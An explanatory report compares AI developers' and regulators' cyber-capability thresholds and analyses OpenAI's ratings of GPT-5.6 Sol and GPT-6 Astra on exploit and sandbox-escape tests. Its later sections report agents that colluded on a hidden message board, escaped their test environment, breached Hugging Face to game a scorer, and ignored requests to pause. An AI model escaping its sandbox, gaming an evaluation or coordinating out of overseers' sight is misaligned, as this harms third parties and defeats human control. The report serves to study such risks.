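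Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. But the Responsible Scaling Policy requires each report to cover only the threat models behind its four thresholds. A new model that was much better at hacking but no more dangerous in those four areas would not trigger an extra report between the regular ones, though Anthropic could publish one voluntarily.

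Under this arrangement, Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview as soon as it saw a reason to, without arguing about whether the model met a definition. But outsiders can't tell from the Responsible Scaling Policy how good at hacking the next model would have to be before Anthropic restricted it.

### One model under four frameworks

The table compares the definitions, with OpenAI's top level included for reference.

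| Developer and level | Definition | What is measured | Attacker assumed | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Unaided, the model writes zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | The model's own ability | Anyone able to set a goal | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Uplift to people | Not specified | Safety case before outside release; protection of the weights |
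| Meta, High | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario behind one of three cyber outcomes | An outcome made possible | State or non-state, high or low skill | Safeguards before release |
| Meta, Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | An outcome made possible | State or non-state, high or low skill | Safeguards before further development |
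| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | None specific to hacking |

Suppose a developer trains a model that reliably finds serious flaws in source code and can write working exploits for flaws that are already public. But when it attacks a hardened system, it gets stuck partway and needs an expert to finish.

OpenAI would place this model below Critical, because it needs the expert and has only written exploits for known flaws. It would probably be High, because it automates the search for new flaws and writes exploits for public ones, which are useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install patches. This rating is uncertain because High refers to automating "discovery and exploitation", and the model exploits different flaws from the ones it finds. OpenAI counts doubt towards the higher level, which would favour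 High. Its evaluators would also need to find out whether the model could write exploits for the flaws it discovers. If it could, it would be closer to Critical than it first appeared.

Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed with the model's help and how much damage they would do, and the description doesn't provide enough information for that. The model could reach Google DeepMind's only cyber level even though it needs an expert user, because an expert who could attack ten companies in the time it once took to attack one would have gained a great deal of uplift. It would still be one level below OpenAI's Critical.

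Meta would probably rate the model High because of the first outcome. The scenario assumes typical security, and exploits for public flaws could be enough against a company that patches late. The case for the second outcome is weaker, since the model finds new flaws but hasn't been shown to exploit them. Meta would have little reason to choose Critical unless the model made one of the scenarios possible and nothing else could.

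On this evidence, the model would not reach any threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would assess the model's hacking ability under the Frontier Compliance Framework and could restrict access, as it did with Mythos Preview.

The frameworks differ most in how they treat human experts. OpenAI treats a model's need for an expert as evidence that the model is below Critical. Google DeepMind has to estimate the uplift a model gives to experts, among others. Experts matter less in Meta's first outcome, because its scenario does not require a hardened target.

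For this model, the frameworks differ less in practice than in their labels. OpenAI and Meta would probably both require safeguards before release, and so would Google DeepMind if it decided the model had reached the level in its framework. The frameworks differ more when a model no longer needs the expert. OpenAI would then have to apply safeguards during development, while Google DeepMind's duties to prevent misuse would still begin with release outside the company.

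### What Californian and European rules count as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A hacking incident counts only if the model carries out the cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

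The act therefore resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold in focusing on autonomy, but it doesn't require the attack to be new or the target to be well defended. The cyber provision doesn't seem to cover a model that only helps a human hacker, however large the resulting damage. An attack on a hardened system would probably fall outside the provision if the invented model's expert completed it, but an attack the model carried out by itself could qualify, even if it used a public flaw against a poorly defended target.

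The act requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a level of ability that a model must not reach. According to Anthropic's summary when it endorsed the bill, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they face financial penalties if they fail to keep the commitments in their frameworks. They must also give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

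Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement will probably depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The act may also encourage developers to write vague thresholds. A clear threshold carries more legal risk, because it is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than that it misjudged "sufficient uplift". Anthropic stresses that the act also has a benefit, since developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensifies.

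The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm. The risk is that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the damage they can do. The Code's examples include automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

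This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar loss, and it covers both help given to people and attacks a model carries out alone. Developers who follow the Code would have to consider the invented model's cyber risk even if an expert always completed its attacks. Europe's definition is closer to the approach of Google DeepMind and Meta, and California's is closer to OpenAI's.

### How OpenAI answers both sets of rules

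In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules with one document. OpenAI uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of severe harm, though it doesn't mention the serious injuries that the act also counts. For cyber offence, it follows the Code's description almost word for word. This definition is broader than California requires because it includes help to human attackers.

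OpenAI adds a Tier 1 below Tiers 2 and 3, which match High and Critical. A Tier 1 model offers no more than people could find in public sources, or gives material technical help with attacks that use known methods.

The tiers do not fit the legal definition of harm well. The upper two describe the same levels of ability as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the legal definition's $1 billion figure is at least a hundred times smaller than the losses that framework counts as severe harm. A less capable model might be able to contribute to a disaster of that smaller size. Even a Tier 1 model could materially help an attacker who used known methods to cause a billion dollars of damage.

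OpenAI could reasonably answer that the tiers are only part of its assessment. It also considers how likely an attack is and how well its safeguards work, and it can refuse to release a model at any tier if the remaining risk is too high. But it doesn't explain why ability levels designed for one scale of harm should work for another. The framework also has no higher cyber tier for a more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra, which has the abilities described in Tier 3, the highest tier.

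OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update its published report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It will review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models in some cases, where the danger is that a model could get around human oversight. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than the law requires, and only that framework contains the promise to halt development at Critical. OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's act, so the state probably could not use the act's penalties for broken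 commitments to enforce that halt.

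## Why was GPT-5.6 Sol placed below Critical and GPT-6 Astra at it?

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model did not complete an attack on any hardened target by itself, although it found flaws in hardened software and built parts of exploits for them. GPT-6 Astra completed two such attacks, one against a browser and one against an operating system.

OpenAI announced Sol's rating in June 2026, when it opened a limited preview of the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, OpenAI also claimed that Sol matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, with about a third of the output. The evidence for each rating is in the model's system card, OpenAI's report on how it tested the model for safety (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026; *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

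### OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used two tests to check whether Sol had reached High. One was a set of 63 capture-the-flag exercises, which OpenAI picked because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%. The other, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, and Sol had to probe each application from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw. It did slightly better on these than earlier models. Neither test could have shown that Sol was at Critical, because the exercises are puzzles and OpenAI's experts consider the web flaws relatively straightforward.

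In VulnLMP, the test for Critical, OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. It also supplied a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it working. This harness could pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. OpenAI describes the computing budget as high but gives no figure.

A crash counted only as a lead. To get credit for more, Sol had to produce a repeatable result, and a checker outside its control had to confirm that the flaw did real damage or gave an attacker some control. Without that rule, a model that reported every crash as a breakthrough would have looked much more dangerous than it was.

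Sol kept up its research for days at a time. It wrote inputs that triggered real flaws, worked out what caused them, and in the best runs gained partial control over a hardened program, such as the ability to read or change memory that should have been off limits. It did this with one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. But it never joined these parts into a full exploit chain, and OpenAI reports that it produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the programs in their standard configurations. In the hospital example, this would be well beyond making a file that crashes the letter program, but short of reaching the patient records.

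OpenAI says Sol fell short of Critical because of weak judgement. The model searched widely enough, but it was poor at choosing which leads to pursue at length, turning crashes into control of the program, and discarding bugs that could only crash it.

OpenAI also says the campaigns "were supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't say who or what redirected them. If people did, Sol fell short even with more help than the Critical threshold allows, which would make the result more convincing.

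OpenAI ran three more benchmarks for information only and did not tie any score to either threshold. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit for each of 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. The test runs V8 without the rest of the browser, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can break into a browser. Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's launch figures, as reproduced by the security vendor Penligent.

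ExploitGym is stricter, because a model gets credit only for a finished exploit. It covers 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw. Sol's best score was 30.3%. SEC-Bench Pro tests the earlier stage, in which a model has to find and trigger flaws in old versions of browser engines with only broad hints. Sol scored 79.1% on it. The two tests use different flaws, so their scores can't be compared precisely, but the gap fits what happened in VulnLMP.

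### What outside testers got out of Sol

Irregular, a security company that evaluates frontier models, tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. Its hardest test suite, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. The model gets an objective, such as reading data it shouldn't be able to read, and must work out how to achieve it without being told where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges: 5 of 44 rated easy, 10 of 77 medium, 4 of 67 hard and none of the 9 rated elite.

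Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three of the successes in general terms. One was a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the database's host machine. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another affected current phones from a major manufacturer, including those with the latest security updates, and let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.

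In the remaining case, Sol had to break out of a sandboxed program. It found a fix that the developers had published 55 minutes before the test began but had not yet shipped to users. Sol worked out what the fix was for and completed a working exploit chain about five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the fix four days later. The flaw wasn't strictly a zero-day, since the developers knew about it, but users couldn't yet install a release that fixed it.

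OpenAI's summary that Sol can find "vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits" understates these results. Sol produced complete, working exploits against real, current products, and some of the exploits were zero-days. The phone exploit is especially hard to reconcile with a rating below Critical, because OpenAI's 2023 framework counted an up-to-date phone as a hardened platform. But the framework's example was an attack that required nothing from the phone's owner, while Sol's exploit worked only after someone had installed the malicious app.

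Irregular nevertheless found that Sol had clear limits against hardened targets. It also found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe of the flaws, so Irregular did not think Sol had reached a new level. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole multi-stage operations, Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. It did worse when it had to stay consistent for a long time or decide quickly. Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's smaller exercises at least once, but its average success rate was only 56% on those that involved avoiding detection.

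The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had early access. OpenAI reports that Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A second simulation had more protection, including antivirus software on every machine. Sol never completed it, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to the network and someone had told it to attack. It added that real company networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

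The simulations came closest to testing Sol against the second Critical condition, which is carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a broad goal. Sol could clearly complete a long operation, but the network it took over was weakly defended, so the result is better evidence for High than for Critical.

### Why unfinished exploits fell short of Critical

The Critical threshold requires "functional" exploits, and Sol never finished one against the hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. An attacker with only partial control of a browser, for instance, is usually still confined to its sandbox.

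One reasonable objection to drawing the line here is that an experienced person can supply what Sol lacked, which was judgement about which leads to pursue. An expert working with Sol might therefore finish exploits that neither would have finished alone. OpenAI's rating doesn't rule this out, because the first condition covers only what the model does without human intervention, not what skilled attackers could do with it.

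It is also hard to tell how much confidence to put in Sol's failure. Sol worked for days on hardened software in these tests, which OpenAI says it ran to "rule out" Critical, but OpenAI did not publish the number of programs, the number of runs or their cost.

A later result gives some reason for caution about Sol's rating. When Irregular tested Astra, it also reported a new FrontierCyber score for Sol of 34 out of 226, or about 15%, up from about 10% in July. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. If Irregular added easier challenges, which it may have, the increase is unimportant. If it found a better way to run Sol, the July tests understated what the model could do. Sol still failed every elite challenge, so the new score doesn't overturn the rating.

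OpenAI rated two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, without running the same long tests on them. Both scored lower than Sol on the capture-the-flag exercises, so OpenAI reasoned that they must be below Critical if Sol was. This reasoning is sensible as long as the exercises rank the models in the right order, but any error in Sol's rating would carry over to the other two.

### Astra's benchmark scores

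OpenAI changed its tests before it rated Astra. It retired the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because models had come close to the maximum scores. It also replaced VulnLMP with a larger set of benchmarks and new tests run by experts. Astra therefore has no published score on VulnLMP, the test that had counted most against a Critical rating for Sol. Readers can compare the two models only on the benchmarks that both took.

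| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find and trigger flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known V8 flaws into exploits, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal port | Turn recently disclosed V8 flaws into exploits | 11.5% | 39.0% at launch, 31.5% in a later appendix |
| ExploitGym | Finish exploits for known flaws, without partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
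| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kinds used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, September run | Reach an objective on a real, current system | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements. Astra reached it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But in the system card, OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because of contamination: Astra may have learned about the software flaws used in the test from its training data.

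In an example from OpenAI, Astra received the description and patch for a V8 flaw from 2023 and failed to write a working exploit for it. It then remembered a different published flaw, exploited that one, and took control of the program. The scoring rules give full credit for any exploit that takes control of the program. Exploiting a remembered flaw is weak evidence that a model can find and exploit unpublished ones.

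OpenAI therefore built a replacement, which it calls an internal port of ExploitBench, from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate fell to 39.0% in the launch figures that Penligent reproduced. OpenAI gave 31.5% in an appendix it added to the system card on September 22, and did not explain the difference. Either figure is roughly three times Sol's 11.5%.

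Stricter scoring probably explains part of the fall from 100% to less than 40%, which makes the fall weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. On the original benchmark, OpenAI pools the best results from five attempts at each flaw and gives credit for partial progress. On the new one, it reports how often the model achieved full control, so Astra would have scored lower even if it had never seen any of the old flaws.

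Astra also found two zero-days during the new test and used them in an exploit. This matters more for a Critical rating than the percentage does, because Astra could not have memorized unpublished flaws and nobody had asked it to look for new ones.

The ExploitBench results that OpenAI published on September 1 may understate Astra's ability, because OpenAI tested the model in its Daybreak Blue configuration, which still refuses some requests. Refusals could have lowered Astra's score on the new set, though not on the test where it scored 100%.

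Astra's lead over Sol is smallest in finding flaws in browser engines, at about six points, and generally larger in tests that require a finished exploit. It is largest in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, where Astra defeated ten of the targets and Sol defeated one. The targets are programs that run code in isolation, read files or filter outgoing traffic, all modelled on software that OpenAI's own systems use. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone because it has further layers of protection around them.

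### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's experts then tested whether Astra could do what Sol had failed to do. In ordinary research of this kind, a person steers the model by suggesting where to look and stopping it from wasting days on a dead end. In this test, the experts could only watch for safety problems and confirm the results. They could not share their knowledge or ideas with Astra or influence its choice of direction.

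Astra got a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software, and a few common research tools. It could use the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI set it to its highest reasoning effort.

Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and turned them into a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

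That extra step makes the comparison with Sol fairer. OpenAI had reported only that Sol failed against programs "in standard configurations". Astra's first exploit would not have met that standard, but its second did.

Astra needed less time for the operating system. Within 12 hours it had found several unknown flaws in the kernel, the core of the system, and had written an exploit that gave an ordinary user full administrator rights. An attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the machine, so the exploit would be one step in a longer attack. On September 1, OpenAI described Astra as combining multiple flaws, but the system card published two days later describes it completing the exploit with one of the flaws it had found. Both accounts describe a complete exploit against a hardened system.

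Irregular's results were less decisive. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and its successes included zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. It also solved 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. Across all of Irregular's tests, Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven elite challenges.

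This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access. If the different conditions explain the different results, OpenAI's should count for more, because a determined attacker could also give Astra web access and plenty of time. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are still evidence that it can't break everything.

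### How the results match the words of Critical

OpenAI does not publish a finding on each part of the threshold. The table sets the reported results against its wording.

| Part of the threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws | Yes, in several real products | Yes, including in a hardened browser and kernel |
| Writes functional exploits for them | Sometimes, but not against OpenAI's hardened targets | Yes, against both hardened targets |
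| Includes the most severe flaws | No critical-severity exploit in OpenAI's tests | Commands run outside the browser's sandbox; full administrator control |
| Succeeds on many hardened critical systems | None reported | Two reported, with broader success on other software |
| Needs no human intervention | Fell short even in supervised campaigns | Experts gave no ideas, but asked for a version that worked on the official browser |
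| Carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network | Solved most multi-stage scenarios, with no reported attack on a hardened network |

OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its plain-language description of the finding closely follows the first condition, and the expert tests fit that condition too.

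The evidence for the second condition is much weaker. In the expert tests, OpenAI chose the target and provided its source code, so Astra had to plan the research but not a campaign. Irregular's scenarios are closer to a campaign, but OpenAI's summary does not describe the targets as hardened or the strategies as new. Astra also succeeded in only 52% of its attempts at Irregular's detection-avoidance exercises, slightly below Sol's 56% in July.

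When the experts asked Astra to adapt the browser exploit, they were correcting their own mistake and gave no hint about how to proceed. The request was technically an intervention, since a person had to notice that Astra had attacked the wrong version. But if it counted as human help, whether Astra met the condition would depend on how carefully the testers had set up the experiment.

The word "many" is a bigger problem, since two hardened targets aren't many. OpenAI can point to the ten Sandbox Bench targets and the 86 FrontierCyber challenges to show breadth, but those results don't show that the targets were hardened. OpenAI describes the Sandbox Bench programs as a first layer that others back up, and Irregular saw no success against anything fully hardened. So the evidence that Astra can break hardened systems comes from different tests than the evidence that it can break many systems.

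OpenAI also doesn't say how many targets it tested Astra on. It says they were hardened software "including" a browser and a kernel, so there may have been others. Astra's two successes would suggest that it could break most software of this kind if those were the only targets, but only that it occasionally succeeds if there were twenty.

Even so, the rating seems right. Browsers and operating system kernels have different designs and defences, and Astra broke each in less than two days. They are unlikely to be the only two hardened programs it could break. OpenAI also treats doubt as a reason to choose the higher level, which supports the rating.

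The same practice made Sol's rating harder to justify than Astra's. To keep Sol below Critical, OpenAI needed good reason to believe that the model couldn't meet the threshold, not just a lack of proof that it could. Its main evidence was days of unsuccessful work on hardened targets, and Irregular also found that Sol had clear limits against them. This evidence is decent, but it would be much stronger if OpenAI had published how many attempts it made.

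### Which OpenAI models are below Critical

| High, below Critical | Critical |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ordinary chats in August 2026, while its coding tool kept the July versions. It treats the August versions as High too.

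GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 as cheaper alternatives to Astra. OpenAI placed both below Critical on the basis of automated tests and reported no expert-led work like Astra's. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original ExploitBench (81.7%) but lower on the recent V8 flaws (5.5%). Its best scores on ExploitGym (22.1%) and SEC-Bench Pro (66.3%) were also lower, though it used fewer tokens to reach them. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol each defeated one target. GPT-6 Luna was weaker than GPT-6 Sol and completed none of the exploits for recent flaws.

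OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol was comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, with no clear improvement, so the newer model's rating depends partly on the older one's. If OpenAI had missed something in its long tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have missed the same thing in GPT-6 Sol, and the automated scores would not have shown it.

In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Sol, the next Sol model to get a published rating, met the Critical threshold, as did GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a review of their system card on the blog thezvi. The review described GPT-6.2 Astra as moderately better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, although Irregular's results showed no improvement. It also suggested that OpenAI might need a level above Critical, since the current framework can't register further increases in capability.

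The name Sol therefore doesn't indicate a model's rating. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are below Critical, but GPT-6.2 Sol is not, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rating can't be inferred from theirs.

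## Did later evidence support placing GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical?

Later evidence mostly supports rating Sol below Critical when it works alone. In December 2026, AISI reported that Sol had failed every attempt to take over a hardened simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is harder to reconcile with the rating, because Sol agents took part in an attack on a real company that used zero-days and had no human direction. But a different model carried out most of the attack, and hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, so the incident is poor evidence of what Sol could do alone.

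### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, on several models at once with many of its usual safeguards turned off. Each agent (a running copy of a model with its own task) was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have something to help them pass, and they broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several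 groups of machines in under 13 hours.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

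### What each model did

OpenAI attributes the main compromise to an unreleased research model. It was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. Its agents found ways out of the test environment and carried out the main chain of steps that led to control of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's first public account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), described this model as more capable than Sol.

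Sol's known part was much smaller. One Sol agent reproduced an already working exploit and used it to run code on a different server. It got some information about that machine, but its attempts to get wider access failed. Other Sol agents read or copied small amounts of private data, in one case with a login they had found on the agents' message board.

This record fits OpenAI's earlier finding that Sol could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI added material to Sol's system card on August 3, after the incident, and did not change that finding.

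Still, the incident is weaker evidence of Sol's limits than it looks. It wasn't designed to test Sol, and once other agents had found a way in, a Sol agent had little reason to look for its own. OpenAI's account shows that Sol contributed little, but we can't tell from it how far a group made up only of Sol agents would have got.

The research model was similar in scale to Sol. If it was no larger, differences in training probably explain much of the difference in what the two did. Training can also improve the poor judgement that OpenAI blamed for Sol's earlier failures. A rating below Critical therefore applies to one trained version of a model and may not hold after more training, which is why OpenAI needed a separate rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

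### Did the attack meet part of the Critical definition?

There is a good case that the group of agents came close to meeting the condition about carrying out a novel attack from a broad goal. They chose Hugging Face as a target, found ways in, and adapted when something failed. Nobody had told them to attack it or given them a plan. Their behavior looks a lot like the self-directed campaigns in OpenAI's Tier 3 examples.

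Whether humans directed the agents is the easiest part to settle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Staff did intervene before the attack, but this hindered the agents. In early July, they took a compromised internal service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, which also wiped an earlier version of the message board. The agents built another within days.

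The agents also used zero-days in software that OpenAI ran for them and in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the incident shows that models can find new ways into real systems without access to the source code. In that respect the task was harder than OpenAI's later tests of Astra, in which the model received the code. But the agents also relied on working logins that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet. Human attackers do the same, and it takes much less skill than finding a zero-day.

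The most important disagreement is over whether the target was hardened. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident demonstrated that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". If "hardened" has the same meaning there as in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has conceded a central part of the definition of Critical. But the remark comes from a passage urging other organisations to improve their defences, and OpenAI probably wasn't using the word in the framework's sense.

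Some evidence suggests that Hugging Face was not hardened in the framework's sense. The agents began with valid user accounts. The company also has to process files that strangers upload, which gives attackers many opportunities. And the agents spread quickly from one server, which suggests that the company's internal barriers were weaker than those of a current browser or operating system, though the speed may also reflect how capable the agents were.

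However, Hugging Face was a fairly difficult target, and "reasonably hardened", the phrase in OpenAI's definition of High, seems about right for it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before they knew who was behind it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A badly defended company might not have noticed the intrusion for months.

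It is also unclear whether the attack was novel. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but that describes who carried it out rather than how. Exposed logins, a flaw in how a service handles files, and spreading from machine to machine are all familiar parts of human attacks. The technical plan probably wasn't novel, but the organisation was, so the answer depends on whether coordinating hundreds of agents counts as a strategy.

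The attack was impressive, but it does not satisfy the other Critical condition, which requires zero-day exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. The agents broke into only parts of two companies' infrastructure, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's.

So the group arguably met the condition about novel attacks, on a generous reading of "hardened" and "novel". 

Saying the same of Sol would require a much larger inference, because its agents mostly repeated or used what others had found.

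### A model and a system of many agents

The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, and OpenAI's threshold applies to "the model", but the number of agents doesn't by itself make the attack irrelevant to the rating. In its expert-led tests, OpenAI counted what up to 64 cooperating copies of Astra achieved as Astra's own ability, which was reasonable because an attacker could also run many copies. The framework sets no maximum number of copies.

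The mixture of models matters more. A group that includes a stronger model can succeed because of that model, which gives the weaker models access they could not have gained themselves. The group's result therefore does not show how capable Sol is on its own.

Sharing also changes what a group can do, even when all its members are equally capable. Suppose an attack has three steps, and any one agent has a 1% chance of solving each. An agent working alone would complete the attack about once in a million attempts. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them finishes is about 0.07%. But if every agent can use a step as soon as anyone has solved it, the group needs only one success at each step. It has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, chance of solving each step, and about a 99.7% chance of solving all three.

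These numbers are invented, and they assume that the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain would be smaller. Agents also interfere with each other. During the attack, some reported on the message board that another agent was blocking their work and ignoring requests to pause.

Even so, the investigators saw this kind of gain. METR found that agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk of failure. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work at some point that traced back to it. OpenAI likewise concluded that pooling had amplified the agents' abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

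Agents can also use what an earlier group discovered. On July 19, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services by using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. An evaluator who saw only that last step would have overestimated what those agents could do from scratch.

This leaves a gap in the case for Sol's rating. Before release, Sol struggled to join pieces into a complete exploit chain, a problem that sharing results between agents helps with most. Its long tests covered many lines of investigation at once, but without an account of how results passed between them, it is hard to tell how closely the tests resembled a large group of cooperating agents.

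### OpenAI's position and the outside review

OpenAI kept Sol at High. On September 1, it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had rated neither Sol nor the research model Critical. In July, OpenAI promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published the outcome.

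The missing outcome matters more for the research model than for Sol because the research model drove the attack. OpenAI stopped training and running it by July 25 and locked away its weights, so a Critical rating at that point would have changed little. Before the attack, the rating would have required safeguards during development, which could have made a large difference.

METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and did not set out to rate either model against the threshold, so their report does not fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, although METR describes the agreed period as starting on June 26. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they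 relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. That is fair, and it helps explain why a dramatic incident doesn't automatically call for a higher rating. The threshold concerns what a model can do, while the decision to attack Hugging Face also depended on what the agents were willing to do. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, with decoy targets outside the assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking.

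### The Zero Energy test

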